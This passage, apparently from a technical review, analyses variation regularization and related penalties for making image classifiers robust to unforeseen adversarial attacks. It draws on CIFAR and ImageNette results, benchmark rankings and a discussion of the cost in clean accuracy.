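| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 34.27% → 42.37% | 25.68% → 31.82% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 0.75 | 1.80% → 5.12% | 0.40% → 3.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 3.99% → 4.96% | 2.42% → 3.48% |

VR raised union accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 14 percentage points, but accuracy remained low. Two of the six regularized networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette scored below the roughly 10% that a classifier would get under any attack by giving every image the same label.

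Most of the improvement is on StAdv. For the ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 changes, accuracy rose by 33.6 points on StAdv, 7.0 points on the larger ℓ∞ attack and 6.0 points on the larger ℓ2 attack. Without the penalty, StAdv capped union accuracy at 0.76%. With it, the ℓ∞ attack capped union accuracy at 13.43%, so even perfect resistance to StAdv would have raised union accuracy by less than two points.

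The figure for ImageNette with an ℓ2 source is low because the ℓ∞ attack can far exceed the source radius when measured in ℓ2. An ℓ∞ change of 12/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 2.6 on a CIFAR image, about five times the source radius, and 18 on a 224-pixel ImageNette image, 37 times the source radius. ImageNette accuracy under this attack was 0.00% without VR and 9.53% with it.

On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiments with three random seeds. VR raised mean union accuracy from 0.52% to 11.58% with an ℓ2 source (standard deviations 0.25 and 0.37) and from 2.16% to 13.35% with an ℓ∞ source (standard deviations 0.28 and 0.83). These gains are too large to be explained by chance in training. Union accuracy also rose steadily with λ for both sources, so the result doesn't depend on a single setting of λ. Against one target, ℓ2 changes of size 1, VR didn't help networks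 trained on ℓ∞ changes. Their mean accuracy was 24.67% without VR and 24.59% with it.

The same penalized ResNet-18 networks also did better than the unpenalized ones in all 14 comparisons on Wasserstein, JPEG, elastic and perceptual attacks. With an ℓ2 source, the penalty raised accuracy from 6.42% to 21.75% on an ℓ1 version of the JPEG attack, from 13.49% to 25.67% on the elastic attack, and from 3.65% to 24.21% on PPGD. On LPA, the stronger perceptual attack, accuracy rose only from 0.49% to 4.12%.

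VR helped less when networks were trained on a colour change. For a network trained on Recolor, VR raised accuracy from 5.38% to 26.81% against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, but only from 0.00% to 0.20% against StAdv, which limited its union accuracy to 0.17%. For a network trained on StAdv, VR raised union accuracy from 0.96% to 4.44%.

### Comparison with TRADES and with known targets

TRADES penalizes changes in predicted probabilities, which can be small even when a confident model's logits move a lot. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, penalizing logit movement with VR had a clear advantage over TRADES in some settings and none in others. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 source, TRADES alone reached a union accuracy of 1.00% and a StAdv accuracy of 1.89%, hardly better than ordinary adversarial training. Adding VR raised them to 14.67% and 42.05%. But on ImageNette with an ℓ∞ source, TRADES alone reached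 a union accuracy of 33.32%, slightly more than the 31.82% from adversarial training with VR.

Dai and colleagues also trained networks directly on the targets, using for each image whichever attack caused the highest loss. This is the MAX method that Tramèr and Boneh used for known attacks, and it shows roughly what is achievable when the defender knows the attacks in advance.

| Images and network | Best VR network | Training on all attacks |
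|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 11.27% | 27.23% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5.38% | 26.12% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 13.26% | 4.98% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 31.03% | 37.25% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 2.59% | 5.04% |

For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, VR closed about two fifths of the gap between ordinary adversarial training and training on every target. The wide ResNet is an exception, which the paper attributes to training for only 100 epochs. VR is therefore useful against unforeseen attacks, but a defender who can list the likely attacks is usually better off training on them.

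### Perceptual adversarial training with VR

Training on a broader source attack is another way to prepare for unknown attacks. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses an LPIPS attack for this, and Dai and colleagues added VR to PAT. The union in the next table covers ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, ℓ2 changes of size 1, StAdv and Recolor. Its ℓ∞ attack is weaker than the one in the first table.

| LPIPS bound in training | λ | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Recolor | Union | LPA, bound 0.5 |
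|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 34.9% | 40.6% | 9.4% | 64.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 31.4% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 80.5% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 29.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

With a source bound of 0.5, VR raised accuracy against the union of the four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, the largest gain in the paper. Doubling the bound without VR worked about as well, giving 27.8%, and adding VR at the larger bound gained only one more point.

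Judging by the last column, the gain at bound 0.5 seems not to come only from better transfer to new attacks. LPA with a bound of 0.5 searches the same LPIPS ball that these networks trained on, so it is not an unseen threat model. Yet the network trained at that bound without a penalty classified only 2.2% of images correctly under LPA. Ordinary PAT had trained the network to resist Fast-LPA, the quicker attack used in training, but not a better search of the same ball. VR with λ = 0.1 corrected much of this failure, and a network that properly resists its own source attack will naturally do better on related ones. This explains the abrupt change between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1 better than a gradual reduction in variation would.

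### One training attack and twelve test attacks

Dai and colleagues (2025) ran broader tests. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against one attack and tested them on twelve: ℓ2 changes of size 0.5, ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, StAdv, Recolor and the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA at medium strength. They compared VR with ALR, which measures movement from the clean image, and with the two noise penalties. The "other ten" column in the table is a simple average over all the attacks except StAdv and Recolor.

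| Source | Penalty | StAdv | Recolor | Average of other ten | Average of all twelve | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 0.79% | 33.69% | 49.6% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| ℓ2 | VR, λ = 0.2 | 13.41% | 48.99% | 52.5% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| ℓ2 | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 17.44% | 51.04% | 51.9% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| ℓ2 | Uniform noise, λ = 5 | 26.22% | 60.22% | 50.3% | 49.16% | 6.23% |
| ℓ2 | Gaussian noise, λ = 0.5 | 16.54% | 58.32% | 51.7% | 49.33% | 4.18% |
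| ℓ∞ | None | 6.34% | 56.27% | 52.1% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| ℓ∞ | VR, λ = 0.2 | 18.98% | 62.12% | 52.5% | 50.50% | 5.08% |
| ℓ∞ | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 19.50% | 61.02% | 52.0% | 50.02% | 5.52% |
| ℓ∞ | Uniform noise, λ = 5 | 42.25% | 70.00% | 50.7% | 51.63% | 8.36% |
| ℓ∞ | Gaussian noise, λ = 0.5 | 34.57% | 70.49% | 52.0% | 52.06% | 6.28% |

With an ℓ2 source, every penalty raised average accuracy from about 44% to about 49%. Union accuracy rose from 0.10% (ten of the 10,000 test images) to between 4% and 6%, which is still lower than a classifier that always gives the same answer would score.

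Much of the average improvement comes from two attacks, StAdv and Recolor. With an ℓ2 source, they account for half of VR's improvement in the twelve-attack average and 88% of the improvement from uniform noise. VR also improved results on the coarsening attack Pixel (from 14.99% to 22.57%), on ℓ∞ changes (from 29.38% to 34.56%) and on Snow (from 24.59% to 29.09%). With an ℓ∞ source, the average over the other ten attacks barely changed under VR, ALR or Gaussian noise, and it fell under uniform noise. So when the source is ℓ∞, these experiments show a benefit against warping and recolouring but little sign of general robustness to unseen attacks.

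Union accuracies from the two papers can't be compared. The 2022 union includes ℓ∞ changes of 12/255 and ℓ2 changes of size 1, while the 2025 experiments use 8/255 and 0.5. The 2022 network is also smaller, and the number of attacks differs. ALR's union accuracy of 31.27% over four attacks therefore doesn't show that it is nearly three times as good as VR, which reached 11.77% in 2022. In the twelve-attack test, where conditions match, the two differ by about half a point, which is within the variation between seeds in the 2022 experiments.

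### Why noise penalties matter for the theory

The noise penalties did about as well as the worst-case ones, and uniform noise gave the highest union accuracy for both sources. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that motivated VR, in which training reduces source variation and an expansion function extends the reduction to the target. The noise penalties don't measure source variation, because the noise is many times longer than any change the source attack allows and they don't search for the farthest features. They should have helped less if source variation were the quantity that mattered.

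The result is consistent with the broader theory. For a given model, the rise in loss above the clean loss is at most a constant times target sensitivity, and any penalty that makes the logits vary less over a wide region may lower that sensitivity. In the fine-tuning experiments that tested the 2025 bound, a noise penalty reduced the models' sensitivity to both attacks. Heavy noise also affects the network outside the source ball, where VR has no direct influence. That may be why uniform noise did best on StAdv, although it lowered accuracy under the ℓ∞ source attack.

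On this view, penalizing source variation is one of several ways to make the logits more stable, and the source threat model has no special role. The experiments support a link between more stable logits and robustness to some unseen attacks, but they provide much less evidence that the expansion function explains it.

Steadier logits may not be the whole cause either, because all four penalties also discourage large logits, which changes how strongly the loss weights different training images. A network penalized for the size of its logits instead of their movement would be a useful control. It would also help to measure how far each unseen attack moves each network's logits relative to the margin. If the theory is right, that ratio should predict which networks resist which attacks, regardless of the penalty used in training.

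### How strong the tests were

The largest gains are on StAdv, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the gains on ℓp attacks. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used the full AutoAttack to test ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, but only one gradient attack each for StAdv and Recolor. Gradient masking could therefore account for part of the gains on StAdv and Recolor.

Their own check for masked gradients with AutoAttack also covers unseen ℓp targets. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each of the four stages:

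| Source and target | After first PGD attack | After second PGD attack | After FAB | After Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 source, ℓ∞ target of 12/255 | 18.23% | 14.73% | 13.43% | 13.43% |
| ℓ∞ source, ℓ2 target of size 1 | 30.56% | 24.93% | 24.38% | 24.38% |

As with the source attack, Square Attack found no errors that the gradient attacks had missed. This is good evidence that the accuracies on ℓp targets are real, but these are the targets on which VR gains least. The table also shows that the first stage, a single attack, would have overstated accuracy by five or six points if used alone.

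A contradiction between two tables in the 2022 paper shows that the Recolor attack in the main results was too weak and missed many successful changes. Accuracy against an attacker who can choose between Recolor and the source attack must be no higher than accuracy against one limited to Recolor. Yet for the penalized ImageNette network trained on ℓ2 changes, the main results give 75.26% accuracy against the attacker with a choice, while the comparison with MAX training gives 44.99% against Recolor alone. For CIFAR-100 the figures are 36.96% and 18.98%. StAdv shows smaller discrepancies of the same kind, such as 34.40% and 32.15% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

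These errors probably don't explain the benefit of VR. In the comparison with MAX training, the union accuracies of the VR networks are only 0.5 to 2.0 points lower than in the main results, still well above most of the baselines. For Recolor, the weak test may have hidden a gain. In the main results, the CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 changes has almost the same Recolor accuracy with and without VR (67.30% and 66.52%). But unpenalized networks trained with one or three attack steps instead of ten scored only 33.43% and 36.41%, and this gap is more likely due to a difference in the test attack than to the number of training steps. The 2025 experiments also showed a large Recolor gain for this source.

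The number of test steps matters most for unpenalized networks trained on weak attacks. The clearest case is the network trained on ten-step Recolor, whose accuracy fell from 86.62% to 39.11% when the test attack ran for 100 steps. The 2025 tests used 20 steps. A longer search would probably lower the accuracies on StAdv and Recolor, but it is unclear whether it would narrow or widen the gap between penalized and unpenalized networks.

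Single results also call for caution because accuracy can vary between runs. The 2025 paper includes two ordinary wide ResNets trained on ℓ2 changes. Their accuracies under the source attack are almost equal (69.70% and 70.02%), but on Recolor they score 44.94% and 33.69%. An 11-point gain on Recolor from one pair of networks could therefore be partly chance.

For adversarial training with and without VR, Dai and colleagues chose the best epoch on the test images, which slightly inflates those 2022 results, but the three-seed differences on CIFAR-10 are far larger than any likely effect. They used the final epoch for PAT, PAT with VR and MAX training, so the comparison with MAX training slightly favours VR. Choosing λ is a harder problem in practice, because the best strength is identified from results on the unseen attacks, which a real defender doesn't have.

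### Where VR stands in benchmarks

A shared benchmark avoids some of these problems by testing all models in the same way. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 published CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. They scored each model by its competitiveness ratio, which is its accuracy on a given attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. If the ResNet-18 classifies 50% of images correctly and the model 25%, the ratio is 50.

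PAT with VR ranked first on the lowest ratio across all the attacks, with 3.30, followed by ordinary PAT with 3.04 and Jin and Rinard's manifold regularization with 2.47. The lead of PAT with VR over ordinary PAT is too small to matter much. Even the top score means that on some attack the model had only about a thirtieth of the accuracy of the specialist for that attack. Every model did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

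On the average ratio, the same three models ranked fourth to sixth, with PAT sixth. The top model, at 67.76, was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, with extra data. The second, at 65.44, was a TRADES model trained only on ℓ2 changes but with a million additional synthetic images. More data of the same kind can improve average robustness to attacks not used in training, although it can't change the threat-model gap of a fixed model. When Dai and colleagues added synthetic images to PAT, the average ratio rose to 69.14, but the worst-case ratio hardly changed.

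Some lessons from single-attack robustness also failed to hold on the benchmark. Among networks trained with PAT, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, because accuracy on elastic attacks fell. StAdv and elastic attacks, which both move pixels, were the hardest for the 16 models.

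MultiRobustBench is not an independent check on VR, because three of its authors, including the first, also wrote the 2022 paper. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from a separate group, tested robust models on 23 data shifts and six unforeseen threat models. It found that extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and "particular regularization approaches" can all improve robustness under such shifts. Its abstract doesn't name the regularizers or rank VR, so this finding supports regularization only in general terms.

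### Other approaches in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to improve robustness to unseen attacks by using better starting points, cleaning the image before classification, and using networks that adjust to the strength of the attack.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks as starting points for robust training. It fine-tunes each network on six small datasets with three fine-tuning methods, using either adversarial training or TRADES with ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The tests cover clean images, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks from AutoAttack, and common corruptions such as blur and snow.

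The best configuration was a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt, with ordinary supervised pretraining on a large version of ImageNet and full fine-tuning with TRADES. Its accuracies across the six datasets and five kinds of test sum to 19.79 out of 30, an average of 66%. On two of the datasets, the best configuration exceeded 80% accuracy on every kind of test. Networks with adversarial pretraining did best only when fine-tuning was short or limited to the last layer.

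These accuracies are far higher than any in the VR experiments, but the tests are easier. They include clean images and the training attack, and they leave out adversarial warping and recolouring, the attacks on which networks trained on ℓp changes do worst. Larger networks did better here, the opposite of the PAT result in MultiRobustBench. The study didn't include VR, but a trainer could add it when fine-tuning a pretrained network. That experiment would show whether the penalty still helps when the starting point is better.

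Purification removes the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. Most purifiers use a generative model trained on similar images. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, avoid this by fitting a compressed representation to each image separately:

1. They shrink the image by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging makes the adversarial change look more like ordinary random noise, which compression removes well.
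2. They fit a tensor network, a compact product of small arrays, to the shrunken image.
3. They enlarge the result step by step and refine it at each resolution. The refinement keeps the new image close to the enlarged coarse version, so that it doesn't simply copy the perturbation back in from the attacked image.

The method works without knowledge of the attack or retraining of the classifier. Lin and colleagues report that its average robust accuracy across different norms is 26.45% higher than that of adversarial training. They also report a 9.39% advantage over other purifiers across several attacks.

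These figures are hard to compare with those for VR. The purifier solves an optimization problem for every image, so an attacker can't easily compute gradients through it. Lin and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also makes it harder to tell whether an attack failed because the defence is robust or because the attacker's search was poor. MultiRobustBench excludes defences with an optimization loop for this reason.

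*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) gives the network the attack strength as a second input. A small added module, which increases the number of parameters by 4.6%, turns this number into a scale and a shift for each feature channel. During training, the strength varies from image to image among ℓ∞ bounds of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255, so that one network can behave like several networks, each specialized for a different strength.

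On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 of this kind averaged 74.66% over the five strengths, compared with 69.79% for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. When Hou and Liu told the network to expect 8/255 regardless of the real strength, it still averaged 73.14%. They also tested bounds that training had skipped:

| ℓ∞ bound at test time | Adversarial training at 8/255 | Conditioned network |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 60.05% | 64.04% |
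| 6/255 | 54.47% | 57.63% |
| 7/255 | 48.70% | 51.35% |

Each of these bounds lies inside the largest ball used in training, although Hou and Liu call them unseen. The adversary is therefore foreseen in the terms of the 2022 theory, and low loss at 8/255 already guarantees low loss at 7/255. The image experiments don't include a bound above 8/255 or a different kind of attack. The method helps when a model is trained for a strong attack but the actual one is weak. VR addresses attacks that are stronger than expected or of another kind, so the two methods could be complementary.

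## What the penalty costs in clean and source accuracy

Variation regularization (VR) lowered clean accuracy in all eight of the 2022 comparisons, by between 1.9 and 13.2 percentage points. The largest drop was for the wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ source, whose error rate on unaltered images rose from 14% to 27%.

### The cost as λ rises

Dai and colleagues trained their networks at several values of λ. In the table, union accuracy covers the source attack and the same four target attacks as before. The ResNet-18 figures are means over three random seeds, and the other figures come from single runs.

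| Images, network and source | λ | Clean accuracy | Source accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, ℓ∞ | 0 | 85.93% | 49.86% | 1.10% |
| | 0.1 | 84.82% | 50.42% | 3.42% |
| | 0.3 | 83.47% | 51.19% | 9.81% |
| | 0.5 | 80.43% | 51.16% | 12.06% |
| | 0.7 | 72.73% | 49.94% | 14.72% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0 | 88.29% | 67.15% | 0.52% |
| | 0.25 | 87.39% | 68.75% | 5.93% |
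| | 0.5 | 86.07% | 68.78% | 8.70% |
| | 1 | 84.71% | 67.39% | 11.58% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (one run), ℓ∞ | 0 | 54.94% | 22.74% | 2.42% |
| | 0.2 | 48.97% | 25.04% | 3.48% |
| | 0.3 | 46.39% | 24.82% | 3.07% |

For the wide ResNet, raising λ from 0 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises union accuracy by 8.7. Raising it further to 0.7 lowers clean accuracy by another 10.7 points and raises union accuracy by only 4.9. The ℓ2 network loses less clean accuracy for each point of union accuracy it gains. Its clean accuracy falls by 2.2 points over the first 8.2-point gain in union accuracy, and by 1.4 over the next 2.9-point gain.

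On CIFAR-100, even the weaker penalties reduce clean accuracy by much more than they raise union accuracy. With an ℓ∞ source, λ = 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 6.0 points and raises union accuracy by 1.1, while λ = 0.3 lowers both. With an ℓ2 source, λ = 0.75 lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points and raises union accuracy by 2.7.

The penalty lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by too much to be chance, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain when λ is high. For a ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ source, the standard deviation of clean accuracy across three seeds was 0.29 without the penalty and 2.04 at λ = 0.5. The wide ResNet's 7.7-point drop between λ = 0.5 and 0.7 comes from one run at each setting, so chance may account for some of it. Choosing the epoch with the highest robust accuracy adds to the uncertainty, because clean accuracy may have been higher at another epoch of the same run.

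### Source accuracy usually holds

Source accuracy rises slightly at moderate λ and then falls back as λ grows. The wide ResNet gains 1.3 points at λ = 0.3 and is level with the ordinary network again at λ = 0.7. In the 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10, VR and ALR raised source accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.0 points.

An image counts towards source accuracy only if the network also classifies it correctly without an attack. At λ = 0.7, the wide ResNet loses 13.2 points of clean accuracy and no source accuracy, so the net loss is in images that the source attack could already make the network misclassify. The network trained without VR is still the better choice against weak attacks. For the ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ source, VR at λ = 0.5 lowers accuracy by 9.9 points with no attack and raises it by 1.4 points at 8/255, so the penalty starts to help somewhere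 between those two strengths.

ImageNette with an ℓ2 source is an exception, as source accuracy fell from 84.99% to 83.08% at λ = 1. A change of size 0.5 is tiny on a 224-pixel image and lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only four points. Source accuracy there therefore measures nearly the same thing as clean accuracy, which fell by 3.7 points. In 2025, Dai and colleagues used ALR on ImageNette with a radius of 1. Source accuracy rose from 83.95% to 84.41%, and clean accuracy fell by only half a point.

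Combining VR with TRADES also tends to lower source accuracy. It fell in six of seven comparisons with TRADES alone, by up to 4.2 points, and clean accuracy fell in all seven, by between 2.6 and 8.7 points. But TRADES usually starts from a higher source accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, so the combination can still be the better network:

| CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ source | Method | Clean accuracy | Source accuracy | Union accuracy |
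|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AT with VR, λ = 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 12.59% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES with VR, λ = 0.5 | 79.11% | 48.98% | 11.78% |
| Wide ResNet | AT with VR, λ = 0.7 | 72.73% | 49.94% | 14.72% |
| Wide ResNet | TRADES with VR, λ = 1 | 75.99% | 50.09% | 15.08% |

For the wide ResNet, TRADES with VR is better than adversarial training with VR in every column. With an ℓ2 source, however, it has 2.9 points more union accuracy but 5.4 points less clean accuracy and 2.5 points less source accuracy.

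Strong noise penalties reduce accuracy substantially. In the 2025 experiments, uniform noise with λ = 5 lowered source accuracy from 50.98% to 40.59% for an ℓ∞ source and from 70.02% to 66.66% for an ℓ2 source. At λ = 1, source accuracy hardly changed in either case, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. The benefit was also smaller, as union accuracy over twelve attacks was 3.01% and 2.48%, compared with 8.36% and 6.23% at λ = 5.

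Two more exceptions come from the same paper. Penalizing features instead of logits, with an ℓ2 source and λ = 5, lowered source accuracy by 6.6 points and clean accuracy by 7.5. With the Snow attack as the source, ALR on logits at λ = 0.5 lowered source accuracy from 92.02% to 83.83% and clean accuracy from 95.89% to 88.84%. With the other seven ImageNet-UA attacks as sources, source accuracy changed by no more than about three points.

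### Warping, colour and perceptual sources

VR raises source accuracy much more when the source is StAdv or Recolor than when it is an ℓp attack. In 2022, setting λ = 1 raised source accuracy from 54.04% to 62.78% for StAdv and by 34 points for Recolor. Clean accuracy fell by 5.7 points for StAdv and by less than one point for Recolor.

This is probably because the ordinary networks had overfitted to a weak training attack. For Recolor, the large drop in accuracy under a longer attack is direct evidence of this. Dai and colleagues report no such comparison for StAdv, but the 2025 results for uniform noise also suggest overfitting. The uniform-noise penalty involves no search for warps or recolourings, yet it raised source accuracy from 56.22% to 73.69% for StAdv (λ = 1) and from 67.48% to 78.21% for Recolor (λ = 2). The ordinary networks were evidently far below the best source accuracy their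 architecture could reach, so a penalty could improve it without any special trade-off.

ALR doesn't fit this account as well. It raised source accuracy by 6.3 points for Recolor at λ = 0.5 but had almost no effect for StAdv at any strength. Its one-step search may be the cause. If the search begins at the unaltered image, the distance it is meant to increase is zero and gives no useful gradient.

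Perceptual adversarial training keeps most of its clean accuracy when VR is added (PAT-VR). With an LPIPS bound of 0.5 and λ = 0.1, clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%, and with a bound of 1 it rose from 71.6% to 72.5%. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the loss of clean accuracy for ℓp sources, but they did not test PAT-VR with λ above 0.1. At λ = 0.1, ℓ∞ adversarial training with VR also loses only about one point, so the weak penalty may fully explain the difference.

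At the smaller bound, adding VR to PAT lowers accuracy by 7.4 points on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and by 7.2 points on ℓ2 changes of size 1. It still raises union accuracy with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy than doubling the bound, which gives 2.9 points more union accuracy than adding VR but 13.5 points less clean accuracy.

### What shrinks when the gap shrinks

The theory concerns the threat-model gap, and VR reduced this gap at every attack strength that Dai and colleagues plotted in 2022. The gap can shrink because the target loss falls or because the source loss rises, and only a lower target loss helps the defender. Their published losses for four ResNet-18 networks make it possible to separate the two:

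| Source | Target | Gap without VR | Gap with VR | Part due to lower target loss | Part due to higher source loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv | 4.20 | 0.85 | 3.02 | 0.33 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2.01 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv | 11.62 | 1.25 | 10.16 | 0.21 |

When the target is a stronger version of the source, a third of the improvement comes from higher loss under the source attack, while for StAdv nearly all of it comes from lower target loss. The table omits one target, ℓ2 changes of size 0.5, because there was no gap to reduce. On that target, the ℓ∞ network's loss rose from 0.93 to 1.27 with the penalty, so it did worse by the measure the theory uses.

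For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, source accuracy was higher with VR than without it at every λ, for both sources, despite the higher source loss. The network must therefore be giving the correct class a lower probability while still ranking it first about as often. An average loss of 0.93 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 39% for the correct class, and a loss of 1.26 to 28%. Smaller logits would have this effect, and they also reduce the penalty.

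Lower confidence also reduces the loss on answers that stay wrong, so it probably explains some of the fall in target loss. Lower confidence can't explain the whole fall, because accuracy also rose, from 28.09% to 33.69% on ℓ∞ changes of 12/255 and by more on StAdv. A cleaner comparison would multiply each network's logits by the constant that gives the lowest source loss before computing the gap. This would leave every answer unchanged and remove most of the effect of scale.

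### Explanations for the lost clean accuracy

In 2022, Dai and colleagues hypothesized that VR lowers clean accuracy by making the decision boundary smoother, which may leave it unable to fit some inputs. They didn't measure the boundary or report accuracy on unaltered training images, which should also fall if the hypothesis is right. Smaller logits can't explain the loss, because rescaling them doesn't change the predicted class.

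One of their experiments counts against smoothness as a general explanation. They trained linear classifiers on two classes of artificial data that differed only in the first coordinate, which was normally distributed around 0.25 for one class and 0.75 for the other. Regularization again lowered accuracy when the attack was weak and generally raised it when the attack was strong. A linear classifier has a flat boundary at any λ, so the penalty can't have made the boundary smoother.

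The data in that experiment don't require a trade-off either, because the boundary halfway between the two means is both the most accurate on clean inputs and the most robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. The drop in accuracy must have come from the penalty, the training procedure, or less overfitting. Less overfitting could lower the reported accuracies because they were measured on the training points.

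In the 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues say only that the trade-off with clean accuracy "aligns" with their clean-to-union corollary, which bounds how far the loss under a choice of attacks (the union loss) can exceed the clean loss. The bound still holds if the union loss falls and the clean loss stays the same, so the corollary gives no reason to expect clean accuracy to fall.

The penalty can also help preserve clean accuracy during fine-tuning. In one experiment, networks trained on ℓ2 attacks were fine-tuned on StAdv alone for ten epochs. Clean accuracy fell from 91.17% to 80.89% without a penalty, but only from 89.43% to 87.24% with ALR in both stages. ALR therefore lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points before fine-tuning but left it more than six points higher afterward. Union accuracy over the two attacks was also 14 points higher with ALR. The benefit isn't general, because adding ALR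 only during fine-tuning on ImageNette clearly lowered clean accuracy for many pairs of attacks.

A third explanation, which is in neither paper, follows from the form of the objective. In the two-class example, suppose the source attack can lower $t$ to $m$ and can move it over a range of width $w$. If training could only scale this image's logits by a factor $c$, it would minimize $\ln(1+e^{-2mc})+\sqrt2\,\lambda wc$. The slope at $c=0$ is $-m+\sqrt2\,\lambda w$, so the best choice is to make the logits zero whenever

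$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,w}.$$

The threshold is 0.71 when $m=w=1$, and 0.14 for an image with $m=0.2$, which the source attack almost causes the network to misclassify. As λ rises, the training objective for more and more images is lowest when the network doesn't respond to them at all, starting with those nearest to failing under attack. Because all images share the same weights, the network may then stop classifying some of these images correctly even when they are clean. This would explain why clean accuracy falls faster at high λ and why source accuracy holds. One could test this by checking whether the newly misclassified images are those with the smallest margins under the source attack.

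None of the three explanations has been demonstrated for image networks. The experiments establish the cost itself, and not its cause.

### Whether the cost is necessary

A conflict between clean accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for some data. In Zhang and colleagues' example for TRADES, the attacker can move any point to one with the other label, so no classifier can be right both before and after the attack. Standard image benchmarks use radii too small for this, so in principle a classifier could be right on every clean image and every attacked version. The accuracy lost in practice therefore comes from limited data, the network or the training method.

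Recent measurements show that the loss of accuracy depends on the training method. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) evaluated 231 models during fine-tuning from networks pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. They trained without attacks and tested with very small ℓ∞ changes of 1/255. On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% as further training improved clean accuracy.

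The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness depended on which weights were updated, not only on the data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a method that changes only the network's bias terms scored over 75% above the average of the seven methods on a measure that combines clean accuracy and robustness. On two harder datasets, a method that inserts small trainable modules around the attention layers did best.

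Li and colleagues also argue theoretically that updating more weights makes a model less robust, but their argument contains an error. In their linear model, full fine-tuning doubles every weight. This leaves all the classifier's answers unchanged, but their formula implies that the classifier can now rely on weaker features. They mistakenly treat the original and added weights as if they acted on independent inputs. The measurements don't depend on this argument.

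Hou and Liu's 2026 network, which receives the attack strength as an input, suggests that part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from making one fixed function handle both clean and heavily attacked images. None of this work tests VR. For VR, the best evidence that some of the drop is avoidable is that different training recipes reach similar union accuracies with very different clean accuracies, as TRADES and PAT do. No experiment has yet eliminated the drop on CIFAR-10 with an ℓp source, and none shows how small it could be.

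### Choosing λ without seeing the target

The best λ depends on the unseen attacks and varies between settings, so a defender can't simply copy it from published results. The strongest penalties in the 2022 experiments range from 0.15 for VGG-16 to 1 for a ResNet-18 with an ℓ2 source.

What a defender can measure is clean and source accuracy on held-out images. One simple rule is to train at several values of λ and keep the one with the highest source accuracy. Applied to the 2022 results on CIFAR-10, it would have chosen these values:

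| Network and source | Chosen λ | Clean accuracy lost | Union accuracy | Union accuracy at the strongest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 2.5 points | 9.81% | 14.72% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 4.1 points | 8.53% | 13.35% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.2 points | 8.70% | 11.58% |

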